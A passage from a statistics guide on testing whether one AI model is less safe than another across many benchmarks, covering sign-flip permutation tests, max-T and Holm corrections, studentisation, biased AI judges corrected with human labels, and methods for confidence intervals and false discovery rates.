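The problem shrinks because sign flips reproduce the covariance between benchmarks even when the labels are not exchangeable. The covariance between the flipped totals is Σ S_gj S_gk, the numerator of the earlier correlation formula. If the true averages are zero, this is also an unbiased estimate of the real covariance between the totals. With many groups, the totals are close to jointly normal, and a joint normal distribution centred on zero is symmetric and fully determined by its covariances. The flips miss only the skewness, which matters less as groups are added.

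*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) shows that a sign-flip test of an average is exact if the differences are symmetric around zero. It also shows that without symmetry, the test's false-alarm rate still approaches the intended level as the sample grows, provided the variance is finite. The argument extends to several outcomes at once.

In the two-benchmark example, each partial test is still valid, so Holm's procedure keeps its guarantee. Max-T may not, but its error rate is at most roughly the number of benchmarks multiplied by the p-value threshold for each. For 20 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5, the threshold was 0.0041, so this ceiling is about 8%. At a correlation of 0.9, it is about 30%. An evaluator with few groups and moderately correlated benchmarks therefore loses little by using Holm's procedure. Asymmetric group sums are a more serious problem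 because they make the partial tests invalid, which no correction for multiple tests can repair.

### When more data does not help

In an unpaired comparison, the evaluator shuffles labels between two separate samples, such as training runs of two methods or two models' answers to different prompts. The error can then persist however large the samples are.

Suppose there are m scores from A with variance σ²_A and n scores from B with variance σ²_B. The difference between the two averages has a variance of

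σ²_A/m + σ²_B/n

As Chung and Romano (2013) showed in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, shuffling the labels in large samples gives a variance of

σ²_A/n + σ²_B/m

The sample sizes have traded places. The two formulas agree only if the samples are the same size or the variances are equal.

For example, suppose a judge scores 4,000 of A's answers and 1,000 of B's for harmfulness from 0 to 10. The models have the same true average, but B's scores have twice the standard deviation. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level then has a false alarm rate of about 18%. If B had the 4,000 answers and A the 1,000, the rate would be 0.4%, and the test would miss many real differences. Collecting ten times as many answers from each model would change neither rate. Yes-or-no scores avoid the problem because two models with the same failure rate have the same score distribution.

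If B were very slightly safer than A, the test would still reject about 18% of the time, and in about half of those cases the evaluator would wrongly conclude that B was less safe. Chung and Romano consider this consequence especially alarming.

The remedy is to studentise the statistic, which means dividing the difference between the averages by its estimated standard error, √(s²_A/m + s²_B/n), where s² is a sample variance. The evaluator recalculates both the difference and its standard error after every shuffle. The test is then exact if the two distributions are identical and approximately correct in large samples if only the averages are equal. Ritzwoller and colleagues tried this on samples of 100 from real earnings data, after shifting men's and women's log earnings to have the same average. The plain test rejected too often, while the studentised test's rejection rate stayed close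 to 5%.

Studentising is less reliable in small samples. Chung and Romano simulated one-sided tests of equal medians on two normal distributions with different spreads. With 101 observations per sample, the false-alarm rate was 23% for the plain test and 6% for the studentised one. With 13 observations in one sample and 21 in the other, studentising only lowered the rate from 15.2% to 14.6%. A comparison of two training methods with five runs each has even fewer observations. If the statistic is an average, using the same number of training runs for each method is a simpler solution.

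Paired comparisons don't need this fix because, as an earlier section showed, a sign-flip test gives the same p-value with or without studentising.

An unpaired max-T test can lose its error guarantee even when each benchmark is studentised, because the largest statistic also depends on the correlations between benchmarks. These correlations may differ between the two models, and shuffling weights them by the wrong sample sizes. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) credits Chung and Romano with a repair for the largest absolute t statistic. The repair uses the bootstrap to convert the statistic into an estimated probability, then runs the permutation test on that probability. Equal sample sizes also solve the problem when the statistics are averages.

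### The dispute over what permutation tests assume

Statisticians argued over these problems, and much of the dispute was about gene studies. In *To permute or not to permute* (2006), Huang, Xu, Calian and Hsu objected that a permutation test for equal averages can produce too many false alarms if the distributions differ in other ways. *Permutation Multiple Tests of Binary Features Do Not Uniformly Control Error Rates* extended the objection to yes-or-no data. As the two-benchmark example shows, equal rates on every feature do not guarantee equal joint distributions.

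Westfall and Troendle (2008), in *Multiple Testing with Minimal Assumptions*, viewed resampling much more favourably. They presented methods with strong control and argued that this control is possible without assumptions about the data.

The two sides can both be right because they have different null hypotheses in mind. The permutation test needs no further assumption if the null hypothesis for a set of benchmarks is that the model labels are exchangeable on that set. If the null hypothesis is that the two models have equal averages on each benchmark, the evaluator also needs an assumption linking the separate averages to the joint distribution.

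Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a closed testing procedure that uses a studentised statistic for each subset of benchmarks and accounts for the correlations within that subset. The procedure controls the family-wise error rate exactly if the joint distributions are equal on all the benchmarks with true null hypotheses, and approximately in large samples if only the averages are equal.

The dispute probably matters little for a paired safety comparison with a hundred or more informative groups, but with ten groups it affects what the evaluator can claim. A significant result is evidence that the two models' scores are distributed differently, but the evaluator needs further support before saying that one model fails more often.

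### A judge that favours one model

A permutation test compares scores, so it cannot separate a difference in the models' behaviour from a difference in how the judge scores them. If an AI judge marks model B's style more harshly, swapping the model labels changes the distribution of the scores. The test correctly detects this difference, but the result does not show that B is less safe.

Evaluators often defend a judge by showing that it agrees well with human raters. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this defence with simulations in which there was no true difference but the judge was biased. Agreement was a poor guide to the false-alarm rate:

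- For ratings on a 1–5 scale, false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only above 0.99.
- For continuous scores, false alarms became steadily more common as the correlation with human scores rose.
- For yes-or-no scores, higher agreement did reduce false alarms. But at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 the rate was still about 37%. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement.)

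A judge that agrees better with humans can still give more false alarms, because agreement depends on both bias and random error, and random error makes the bias harder to detect. Suppose two models are equally harmful, but a judge scores B's answers 0.1 points too high on average on a 10-point scale, over 400 independent prompts. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 2, a one-sided test gives a false alarm 26% of the time. A more consistent judge that reduced the standard deviation to 1 would agree better with humans but give a false alarm 64% of the time. With 1,600 prompts, the more consistent judge's false alarm rate would be 99%.

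#### Correcting the judge with human labels

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, a method that estimates the judge's bias from a random sample of answers that humans have also scored. For a paired comparison, its simplest form is

corrected difference = average judge difference on all prompts + average of (human difference − judge difference) on the labelled prompts

The standard error includes the uncertainty in both averages. Subtracting the estimated bias and then testing the adjusted scores as if they were human scores would overstate the evidence.

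In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, six AI judges scored the writing quality of 860 real student essays on four topics. Their agreement with human raters was 0.66 on weighted kappa, which researchers usually call "substantial". The judges' average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019). But trained human raters had also scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). A correction based on 30 human-rated essays per topic raised the judges' p-value to 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples of essays, the corrected test found a difference in 5% of them. The statistical problem is the same when AI judges score text from AI models.

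A biased judge can also hide a real difference. In a simulated comparison of two prompts, one prompt was truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale but produced shorter answers, and the judge gave longer answers higher scores. The judge's scores showed an average improvement of only 0.24 points, and correcting for the bias raised this to 1.46.

The correction has requirements of its own. The evaluator has to choose the labelled prompts at random and have humans score both models' answers to each one. Any prompts used to tune the judge must be separate from these. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labelled prompts and gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

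N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N))

N is the number of prompts, N_lab is the number with human labels, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. With 300 prompts, 30 labels and a ρ² of 0.4, the data give about as much precision as 47 human labels would alone.

Thirty labels are probably far too few for many safety benchmarks. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing no failures, in which case the evaluator can't learn from it how the judge scores failures. The evaluator would need several hundred labels or a benchmark with harder prompts. If the prompts come in groups, it is also safer to sample whole groups.

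Arawjo reports that Gao and colleagues published a corrected version of the paired permutation test in August 2026. For a family of benchmarks, an evaluator can calculate a corrected p-value for each benchmark and then apply Holm's procedure.

#### When two judges disagree

The choice of judge can decide whether a result is significant. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI research assistants on 65 questions with 931 grading criteria. The table shows the average share of criteria that two of the assistants met, weighted by importance. The p-values are from paired permutation tests on the same questions.

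| Judge | OpenAI DeepResearch | Gemini DeepResearch | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 69.2% | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.1% | 81.0% | 0.219 |

Both judges scored the same assistant higher, but an evaluator who used only one judge would have reported either strong evidence of a difference or almost none, depending on the judge. The benchmark's original evaluation used a third judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the OpenAI assistant scored slightly higher, 70.3% to 69.3%.

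The two judges in the table agreed on 78.5% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.53. The Gemini judge gave the Gemini assistant a smaller lead than the Claude judge did, so there is no sign here of a judge favouring its own developer's system. There is no human score to show which judge is more accurate.

#### One bias across the whole suite

When many benchmarks share a judge, the judge's bias can produce the same false difference on all of them. Suppose models A and B are equally safe on twelve benchmarks, but the judge's bias against B's style shifts every result by one standard error. If the benchmarks' random errors are independent, each benchmark has a 26% chance of a false alarm. The combined test with Stouffer's function has a 97% chance, because it is designed to detect small shifts in the same direction.

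If a judge consistently prefers one model, synchronised flips do not remove that bias, because the preference is part of the average difference between the models' scores. A broad decline across benchmarks scored by the same judge is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. It helps to include some benchmarks that need no judge, such as multiple-choice questions.

### Choices made after seeing the results

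The table shows how often an evaluator would report a false difference after making one of these choices to get the best result.

| Choice made after seeing the results | False-alarm rate | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the five strongest of 20 independent benchmarks and correct for five | 19% | Correct for all 20 |
| Test in whichever direction looks stronger | 10% | Use a two-sided or two-direction test |
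| Use the best of three combining functions | Up to almost 15% | Combine the three results in an extra layer |
| Use the prompt groups that give the smallest p-value | Depends on the groups | Report the largest p-value |
| Test ten checkpoints at 0.05 each | 40% if the tests are independent | Test each at 0.005 |

When prompts can be grouped in several ways, reporting the largest p-value is valid if at least one grouping is correct, because that p-value is never smaller than the one from the correct grouping.

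*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* describes a more general repair. The evaluator lists every version of the analysis they could have used, such as counting ambiguous answers as safe, unsafe or half-safe. They then run every version on every flip and apply the first step of min-P to the results. All the versions must use the same flips, so the evaluator should flip the largest groups that any version requires. The method cannot account for versions that the evaluator tried but forgot to list.

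Researchers can sometimes change an analysis after looking at the data without invalidating a permutation test. *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind* considers medical trials in which they change the outcome or the test statistic before learning who received which treatment. A permutation test of the changed analysis is still valid if the data they looked at are independent of the treatment labels.

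With sign flips, the corresponding rule is that a decision must be the same under every flip. An evaluator may drop a benchmark because the models differ on fewer than five prompt groups, since flipping does not change that number, but not because B did well on it. Reading unlabelled answers is also risky, because someone who knows the models may recognise their styles.

#### Testing at every checkpoint

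Bonferroni's correction splits the 5% error rate equally among the planned tests, but unequal shares are also valid. A developer who compares each new checkpoint with the old model could assign 3% to the release candidate and divide the remaining 2% among the earlier checkpoints.

Entering each checkpoint's score differences as extra columns in max-T can save power, but the labels may then fail to be exchangeable in the way described at the start of this section. Suppose failures are rare, and the old model and two checkpoints are all equally safe. When the old model fails on a prompt, both checkpoints usually look better, which gives (−1, −1). When a checkpoint fails, usually only that one looks worse, which gives (+1, 0) or (0, +1). These are the earlier example's differences with the signs reversed, so the excess false alarms would wrongly indicate a decline in safety. The error shrinks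 with many groups, but splitting the 5% avoids it altogether.

### Checks an evaluator can run

#### Compare a model with itself

The evaluator can check the guarantee by comparing model A with itself. They generate two fresh sets of answers from A, label one of them B, and run the whole procedure, including the judge. If they already have several runs per prompt, they can split those in half instead. One significant result is weak evidence of a problem, because it should happen up to 5% of the time. Ten or more of 100 independent comparisons would give significant results by chance only about 3% of the time, so that outcome would suggest an error in the code or a difference in how the two sets were generated or graded.

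This check cannot reveal a judge that dislikes one model's style, because both sets have the same style. It is also unlikely to reveal prompt groups that are too small, because a model has the same tendencies on each topic in both sets, and these tendencies cancel out.

#### Swap the labels at random

To check the error guarantee, the evaluator takes the real table of score differences, multiplies all the differences in each prompt group by the same random sign, and treats the result as new data. They repeat this at least a thousand times, running the full procedure each time, including any choices that depended on the results. If the procedure finds a difference in more than about 5% of runs, the code is wrong or those choices have broken the guarantee.

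The simulation assumes the groups are right, so a good result does not show that they are. To test the groups, the evaluator can swap labels in larger groups, such as whole topics, while still analysing the data with the original groups. In the earlier example of 400 prompts in 50 related groups, swapping labels by group but analysing each prompt separately would produce false alarms about 36% of the time.

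A variation of this check covers the case where the two models have equal averages but their results are not exchangeable. The evaluator subtracts each benchmark's average group sum from its column, which makes the averages equal but keeps any asymmetry. They then draw whole rows at random with replacement to make new tables of the same size. If the procedure reports differences in clearly more than 5% of these tables, there are too few groups to support a claim about failure rates. The check is unreliable with only a handful of groups, because the evaluator cannot estimate the shape of the distribution from so few rows.

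#### Repeat with coarser groups

If merging related groups barely changes the p-values, the original groups were probably large enough. If a p-value rises sharply after merging, either the groups that were merged depend on one another or too few groups remain to produce a small p-value.

The standard errors help distinguish these explanations. The evaluator subtracts the benchmark's average score difference from each prompt's difference and calculates √(Σ S_gk²) for both groupings. The two values should be similar if the original groups were independent. A much larger value for the coarser groups suggests dependence, and the evaluator should then use the coarser result.

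#### Repeat with a second judge

The second judge should come from a different developer and score the same answers. If only one judge's scores show a difference, the evaluator should not report the smaller p-value. The plan can require both judges' scores to show the difference, which means using the larger p-value on each benchmark before correcting for multiple tests. Human labels on a random sample can then help show which judge is biased.

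Agreement between judges is reassuring but not conclusive, because they may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. If B's answers are much longer or shorter than A's, human labels are worth collecting even when both judges agree.

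## How the procedure compares with the alternatives

The simplest alternative to max-T is Holm's procedure on the same paired tests. It needs no synchronised flips, and existing software can run it. For example, the Python package *evalci* takes a table of item-level scores, runs a sign-flip test for each comparison and applies Holm's correction across all of them. If the table names each item's benchmark, the package compares two models with one test per benchmark. It flips each item separately, so an evaluator with related prompts should enter the total score of each prompt group as a single item.

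### Holm's procedure against resampling

Arawjo ran simulations to choose a default correction for a similar package, evalstats. In each simulated evaluation, 3 to 20 models answered the same 15 to 1,000 items, and the analysis compared every pair of models, so 20 models required 190 tests. Arawjo ran each combination of settings 500 times and measured power as the share of runs in which the best model differed significantly from every other.

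The table shows five of the eleven strategies. "Romano–Wolf" here means a bootstrap step-down method. "Westfall–Young" relabels the data, so it is closest to the max-T procedure described earlier.

| Correction | Family-wise error, yes-or-no scores | Power, yes-or-no scores | Family-wise error, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores | Time, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% | under 0.1 ms |
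| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% | 0.1 ms |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% | 14 ms |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% | 528 ms |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% | under 0.1 ms |

Resampling brought the error rate closer to the permitted 5% but raised power by only about one percentage point over Holm's procedure. Westfall–Young's error rate reached 6.9% with 50 yes-or-no items. A permutation test's error rate can't exceed 5% if the labels are exchangeable and the software counts the flips correctly, so one of those conditions probably failed. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer's procedure for fewer items or when any model has fewer than five results of the rarer kind, such as failures. Westfall–Young takes half a second, which slows a large simulation but hardly matters for one comparison of two models.

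The error rates seem to come only from cases where no models differed. Holm's and Bonferroni's rates are identical, as they must be when no models differ, because both procedures then raise a false alarm only if the smallest p-value falls below the same threshold. The simulations therefore support weak control, while the case for strong control still depends on the proofs.

These simulations compare many models on one benchmark, whereas a safety evaluator compares two models on many benchmarks. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using logical links between comparisons. For example, if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C. Separate benchmarks usually have no such links, and without them Shaffer's procedure is the same as Holm's. For fewer than about 30 prompt groups, the recommendation therefore becomes Holm's procedure.

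The correlations also differ. When models' scores are equally variable and equally correlated, two differences between models have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 if they share a model, and zero if they don't. Safety benchmarks can be anything from unrelated to nearly identical, so max-T may gain more or less over Holm's procedure than it did here. The warning about rare results matters more for safety benchmarks, since a model that fails on 1% of prompts produces an average of only five failures in 500 prompts.

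Overall, this is weak support for max-T as a way to find more differences.

### When only published scores are available

Max-T and paired tests both need results for each prompt. The comparison of nine models in *evalci*, mentioned earlier, used only published accuracies on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, so its tests had to be unpaired. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

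One of those gaps was the 0.8-point difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An unpaired calculation gives it a standard error of 0.37 points and an uncorrected p-value of about 0.03. If the two models' per-question results had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test would give a standard error of 0.26 points and a p-value of about 0.002.

An evaluator with only published scores can run unpaired tests and apply Holm's correction, but can't use nonparametric combination or max-T, because both need results for each prompt group to flip. The unpaired tests may overstate the evidence if the published margins of error don't account for related prompts.

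### Clustered standard errors and mixed models

With item-level data, an evaluator can also allow for related prompts by using a clustered standard error, which Evan Miller recommended for AI evaluations in 2024. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the formula for a score difference is

SE = (1/n) √(Σ (S_g − n_g d̄)²)

where n is the number of prompts, n_g is the number in group g, S_g is the group's sum of score differences, and d̄ is the mean score difference. The evaluator divides d̄ by this standard error and gets a p-value from the bell curve.

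The standard deviation of the mean under random sign flips is (1/n) √(Σ S_g²), which differs from the clustered standard error only by not subtracting the average. With hundreds of groups and a small difference, the two methods give nearly equal p-values. Clustered standard errors with Holm's correction are then a reasonable shortcut, and they provide confidence intervals without assuming symmetry.

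With few groups, the clustered formula can give p-values that are far too small. Benchmark H1 in the hand-computed example had group sums of 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Their total, 12, is six standard errors from zero under the clustered formula, which gives a p-value of about one in a billion. The exact sign-flip p-value was 1/64. Using a t distribution raises the clustered p-value to 0.0014, which is still about a tenth of the exact one.

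Mixed models extend this approach to more than two models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* describes each score as

score = overall mean + model effect + cluster effect + question effect + noise

The paper applied this to six open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, grouped into 14 subjects. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Paired tests found significant differences in five of the 15 pairs, and three remained significant after Holm's correction. The first mixed model left out the question effect and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference between models. Adding the question effect reduced this to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 points from paired tests. Two of the three differences were also significant in the full model, while the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of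 0.0033.

This statistical model uses the same cluster effect for every AI model, so the effect cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one AI model's score from another's. The statistical model therefore treats score differences within a subject as independent, even if one AI model is unusually willing to discuss that subject. To allow for this, the evaluator needs a separate effect for each combination of AI model and prompt group. The fitting software can also estimate the variation between clusters as zero when the data are yes-or-no and weakly clustered, as the paper found in an early simulation. Flipping whole groups avoids both problems because it doesn't require estimating that variation.

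### Averaging scores or combining p-values

*Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework developed at IBM that handles several metrics and datasets together. When several metrics score the same outputs, the framework puts them on a common scale, reverses those for which lower is better, averages them into one score per prompt, and runs an ordinary paired test on the averages. Because this tests whether a model is worse overall, gains on some metrics can hide losses on others.

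When datasets have different prompts, the framework instead combines their p-values with a weighted harmonic mean. For K equally weighted p-values, this is

K / Σ (1/pₖ)

and a further adjustment accounts for the number of tests. The method needs no resampling. Like Tippett's function, it depends mostly on the smallest p-values. If one of twelve benchmarks has a p-value of 0.001 and the rest have 0.5, the harmonic mean is 0.012. If all twelve have 0.15, it is 0.15. Fisher's function gave 0.22 and 0.005 for the same two cases when the benchmarks were independent, so the harmonic mean is a poor choice for detecting many small declines.

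Ackerman and colleagues tested the framework on 15 systems that complete code in four programming languages. Every pair of systems differed significantly, and simple averaging gave the same top six in a slightly different order. The experiment shows that the framework runs on realistic data, but it does not test the framework's error rate.

For multiple comparisons, the framework uses Holm's procedure with Zbyněk Šidák's slightly more lenient thresholds. Holm's original thresholds control the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the tests. Ackerman and colleagues state that the Šidák variant does too, but it can fail for one-sided tests with negatively correlated results. The excess is trivial, since with a 5% target the error rate cannot exceed 5.13%.

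### Tolerating a share of false findings

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings, counted as zero when there are none. Controlling it at 5% is less strict than controlling the family-wise error rate, because a long list may contain a few errors. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets

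p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 × i/K

where i is its position in the list. It then rejects that null hypothesis and all those before it. In the hand-computed example, the second p-value of 0.016 is below its threshold of 0.025, but the third, 0.047, is above 0.0375. The method therefore identifies H1 and H2, as max-T did.

The gain is larger when the models differ on many benchmarks. In Arawjo's simulations, Benjamini–Hochberg had four to five percentage points more power than Holm's procedure. The table's low error rates for Benjamini–Hochberg are misleading, because when no models differ, every finding is false and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some differences are real, the procedure's family-wise error rate can be much higher than 5%.

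Each clear difference also raises the p-value threshold for the next benchmark. If ten of 20 benchmarks clearly differ, the threshold for the eleventh is 0.0275, compared with 0.0051 under max-T for independent benchmarks. An evaluator could therefore get a doubtful benchmark reported as different by adding others that are certain to differ. The standard guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence, but not every case in which harmful compliance and over-refusal move in opposite directions. A version valid under any dependence divides the thresholds by about 3.6 for 20 benchmarks, which removes much of the gain.

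The choice of family also matters in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how access, search and citations affect benchmark results. The study applied Benjamini–Hochberg to its main tests but reported uncorrected p-values for separate analyses of BBQ and SafetyBench, which it treated as exploratory. Reporting uncorrected p-values is reasonable if readers treat them as leads to follow up, but they would not support a list of benchmarks on which models differ.

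False discovery rate control suits an internal screen where the developer will retest every benchmark it flags. Controlling the family-wise error rate is better when the list of flagged benchmarks will be published or could delay a release.

### Counting the benchmarks that differ

Some readers want to know only how many benchmarks got worse, not which ones. Counting the p-values below 0.05 does not answer this reliably. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, simulated 100 datasets on which two algorithms performed equally well. Counting p-values this way produced at least one false difference in 96% of runs.

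They recommended a lower bound instead. To test whether there are real differences on at least u of N datasets, the evaluator sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest. The Bonferroni version is

p = (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

where p₍ᵤ₎ is the u-th smallest p-value. The Fisher version applies Fisher's textbook formula to the same remaining p-values. The bound is the largest u for which this test and the tests for all smaller values of u reject.

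In the earlier example of twelve independent benchmarks, each with a p-value of 0.15, the Fisher version gives a bound of eight, the same as closed testing. But the textbook Fisher formula assumes independence. When Dror and colleagues made two-thirds of their simulated datasets correlated, the Fisher bound was too high in 23% of runs, compared with 5% for Bonferroni. They therefore recommended Bonferroni for dependent datasets and Holm's procedure for identifying which ones differ. Closed testing with synchronised flips does not require the benchmarks to be independent.

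To count declines in safety, the evaluator also has to use one-sided p-values, because a count of differences can include improvements as well as declines. In one comparison of two language-processing models across 23 languages, Holm's procedure identified six differences, three in favor of each model.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the size of the difference on every benchmark together. It assumes that the true differences vary around a common average, and moves each observed difference towards that average:

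estimate = average + w × (observed − average), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true differences across benchmarks and s is the standard error on a given benchmark. Suppose the average decline is 1 point, τ is 2 points and the observed decline on one benchmark is 5 points. The estimated decline on that benchmark is 4.2 points if s is 1 point, but only 1.8 points if s is 4 points.

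Hierarchical models pull each benchmark's estimated difference toward the average across benchmarks. This makes extreme results on noisy benchmarks less misleading, but it can also hide a real decline on a small benchmark that measures something unusual. With 12 to 20 benchmarks, τ, the spread of the true differences across benchmarks, is hard to estimate, and the results may depend on what the evaluator assumes about it. Hierarchical models also do not, in general, guarantee a limit on the family-wise error rate.

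They are more useful when data from many models are available. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted one to 29,923 results from 54 AI models on nine benchmarks, run in 13 scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks). The fitted model includes a separate effect for each combination of benchmark and AI model, and these effects can change the rankings even if average performance stays the same. A developer that keeps item-level results for its earlier models could similarly estimate how much the differences between successive models usually vary.

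Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied related statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, as in the earlier example of 24 requests for bomb-making instructions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the statistical models often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but required more assumptions about the data.

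The same statistical models separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to one question. On two reasoning tasks where a set of AI models averaged about 83%, repeated answers varied less on one task, while scores varied less between questions on the other. This can help an evaluator decide whether to add more prompts or more runs.

### Earlier uses of nonparametric combination in machine learning

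The closest precedents for the full procedure come from researchers at the University of Padua, who have used nonparametric combination to choose between prediction models. In *A permutation-based solution for Machine Learning model selection*, Ceccato, Arboretti and colleagues (2021) ranked models on several error measures at once, using a consumer survey and a brief simulation. They wanted to help manufacturers predict how customers would react to new products.

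*Multivariate Permutation Test for Model Selection* (Barzizza, Ceccato and Salmaso, 2023) describes a version of the procedure for comparing five prediction methods, including random forests and gradient boosting. It calculates four measures from each prediction: absolute error, squared error, percentage error and squared logarithmic error. It then compares every pair of methods on each measure with paired permutations and combines the results into a ranking. This is like applying four scoring rules to one safety benchmark. Because all four measures come from the same predictions, they are probably more strongly dependent on each other than most safety benchmarks are.

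Barzizza, Biasetton and Ceccato (2023), in *Multi-aspect permutation tests for model selection*, tested for differences in the average and variability of prediction errors. They report that the method performed well on simulated data from several distributions and on real data.

An evaluator could also add a column for severity, such as the share of answers that score 8 or more out of 10 for harmfulness. Suppose model A scores 2 on every prompt, while model B scores 0 on four-fifths of them and 10 on the rest. Their averages are equal, but only B gives extremely harmful answers. The added column would let the combined test detect this difference.

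These studies show that nonparametric combination can compare models on several correlated measures. They are weaker evidence that it works for safety evaluation, where the main difficulties are shared prompts, rare failures and biased judges.

### Measuring the size of a difference

The main objection to the procedure is that a p-value does not measure how much less safe one model is than the other. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of independent prompts. With 100,000 prompts, a decline of 0.2 points has a one-sided p-value of 0.02. With 100 prompts, a decline of 5 points has a p-value of 0.06. A list of declines with p-values below 0.05 would include the first and leave out the second, although the second could matter far more.

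The best reply is to report simultaneous confidence intervals alongside the list. These are wide enough that, in at least 95% of comparisons, every interval contains its true difference. The simplest way to get them is to raise each interval's confidence level to 0.95^(1/K), which is 99.74% for K = 20 benchmarks. This correction is also due to Šidák, and it works for two-sided intervals based on normally distributed estimates, however the estimates are correlated.

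Suppose a benchmark has 300 independent prompts, of which B alone fails 12 and A alone fails 4. B's observed pass rate is then 2.7 points lower than A's. The 95% Bonett–Price interval for this decline, a method for paired yes-or-no data that Arawjo recommends, runs from −0.1 to 5.4 points. After Šidák's correction for 20 benchmarks, it runs from −1.6 to 6.9 points. The evaluator cannot show that B is worse on this benchmark, but also cannot rule out a decline of several points.

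Max-T can also produce simultaneous intervals, and these should be narrower when benchmarks are correlated. But Arawjo found that a bootstrap version was unreliable for yes-or-no scores in small samples. The table shows how often all the intervals contained their true values.

| Items | Šidák | Bootstrap max-T |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.5% | 78.0% |
| 30 | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 92.6% |
| 100 | 97.8% | 95.3% |

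In the worst setting, the max-T intervals were all correct only 3% of the time. A likely cause is that the models rarely disagree. If two models disagree on 2% of prompts, a sample of 50 prompts has a 36% chance of containing no disagreements. The difference is then exactly zero in every bootstrap resample, so the resamples provide no basis for a margin of error.

For continuous scores, the max-T intervals were correct at least 95% of the time on average at each of these sample sizes. Arawjo recommends Šidák's correction below 100 items and found that max-T came closer to the intended 95% with about 200 items or more. Šidák's intervals for yes-or-no scores were about 36 points wide on average, so it is hard to estimate the size of a difference from a small sample even when the method is sound.

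A benchmark can be on the step-down list even though its simultaneous interval includes zero, because max-T relaxes its threshold after each finding, while the intervals correct for the whole family throughout. The test plan should state that the step-down procedure determines the list and that the intervals describe the sizes of the differences.

### Choosing a method

Several rows of this table may apply to the same comparison. The cut-offs for the number of prompt groups are rough.

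| Situation | Suggested method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 30 prompt groups | Exact sign-flip tests with Holm's correction | May be unable to reach significance on a long list of benchmarks |
| Hundreds of groups, strongly correlated benchmarks | Step-down max-T | Requires exchangeable labels or enough groups to make up for their absence |
| Hundreds of groups, weakly correlated benchmarks | Clustered standard errors or sign flips, with Holm's correction | Gains nothing from the correlation |
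| A sharp decline expected on one or two benchmarks | Max-T from the start | Weak at detecting many small declines |
| Small declines expected on many benchmarks | Nonparametric combination with Fisher's function, then a closed-testing count | May not identify any single benchmark |
| Only published scores available | Unpaired tests with Holm's correction | Low power, and no way to check for related prompts |
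| A decision about which benchmarks to retest | Benjamini–Hochberg | Some findings on a long list may be false |
| A decision that requires B to be no worse anywhere | Non-inferiority tests, all of which must succeed | Needs large samples and a margin for each benchmark |
| An estimate of the difference on each benchmark | Simultaneous intervals with Šidák's correction | Wide in small samples |
| Estimates that draw on many models and benchmarks | A hierarchical model | Can shrink a real decline on one unusual benchmark |
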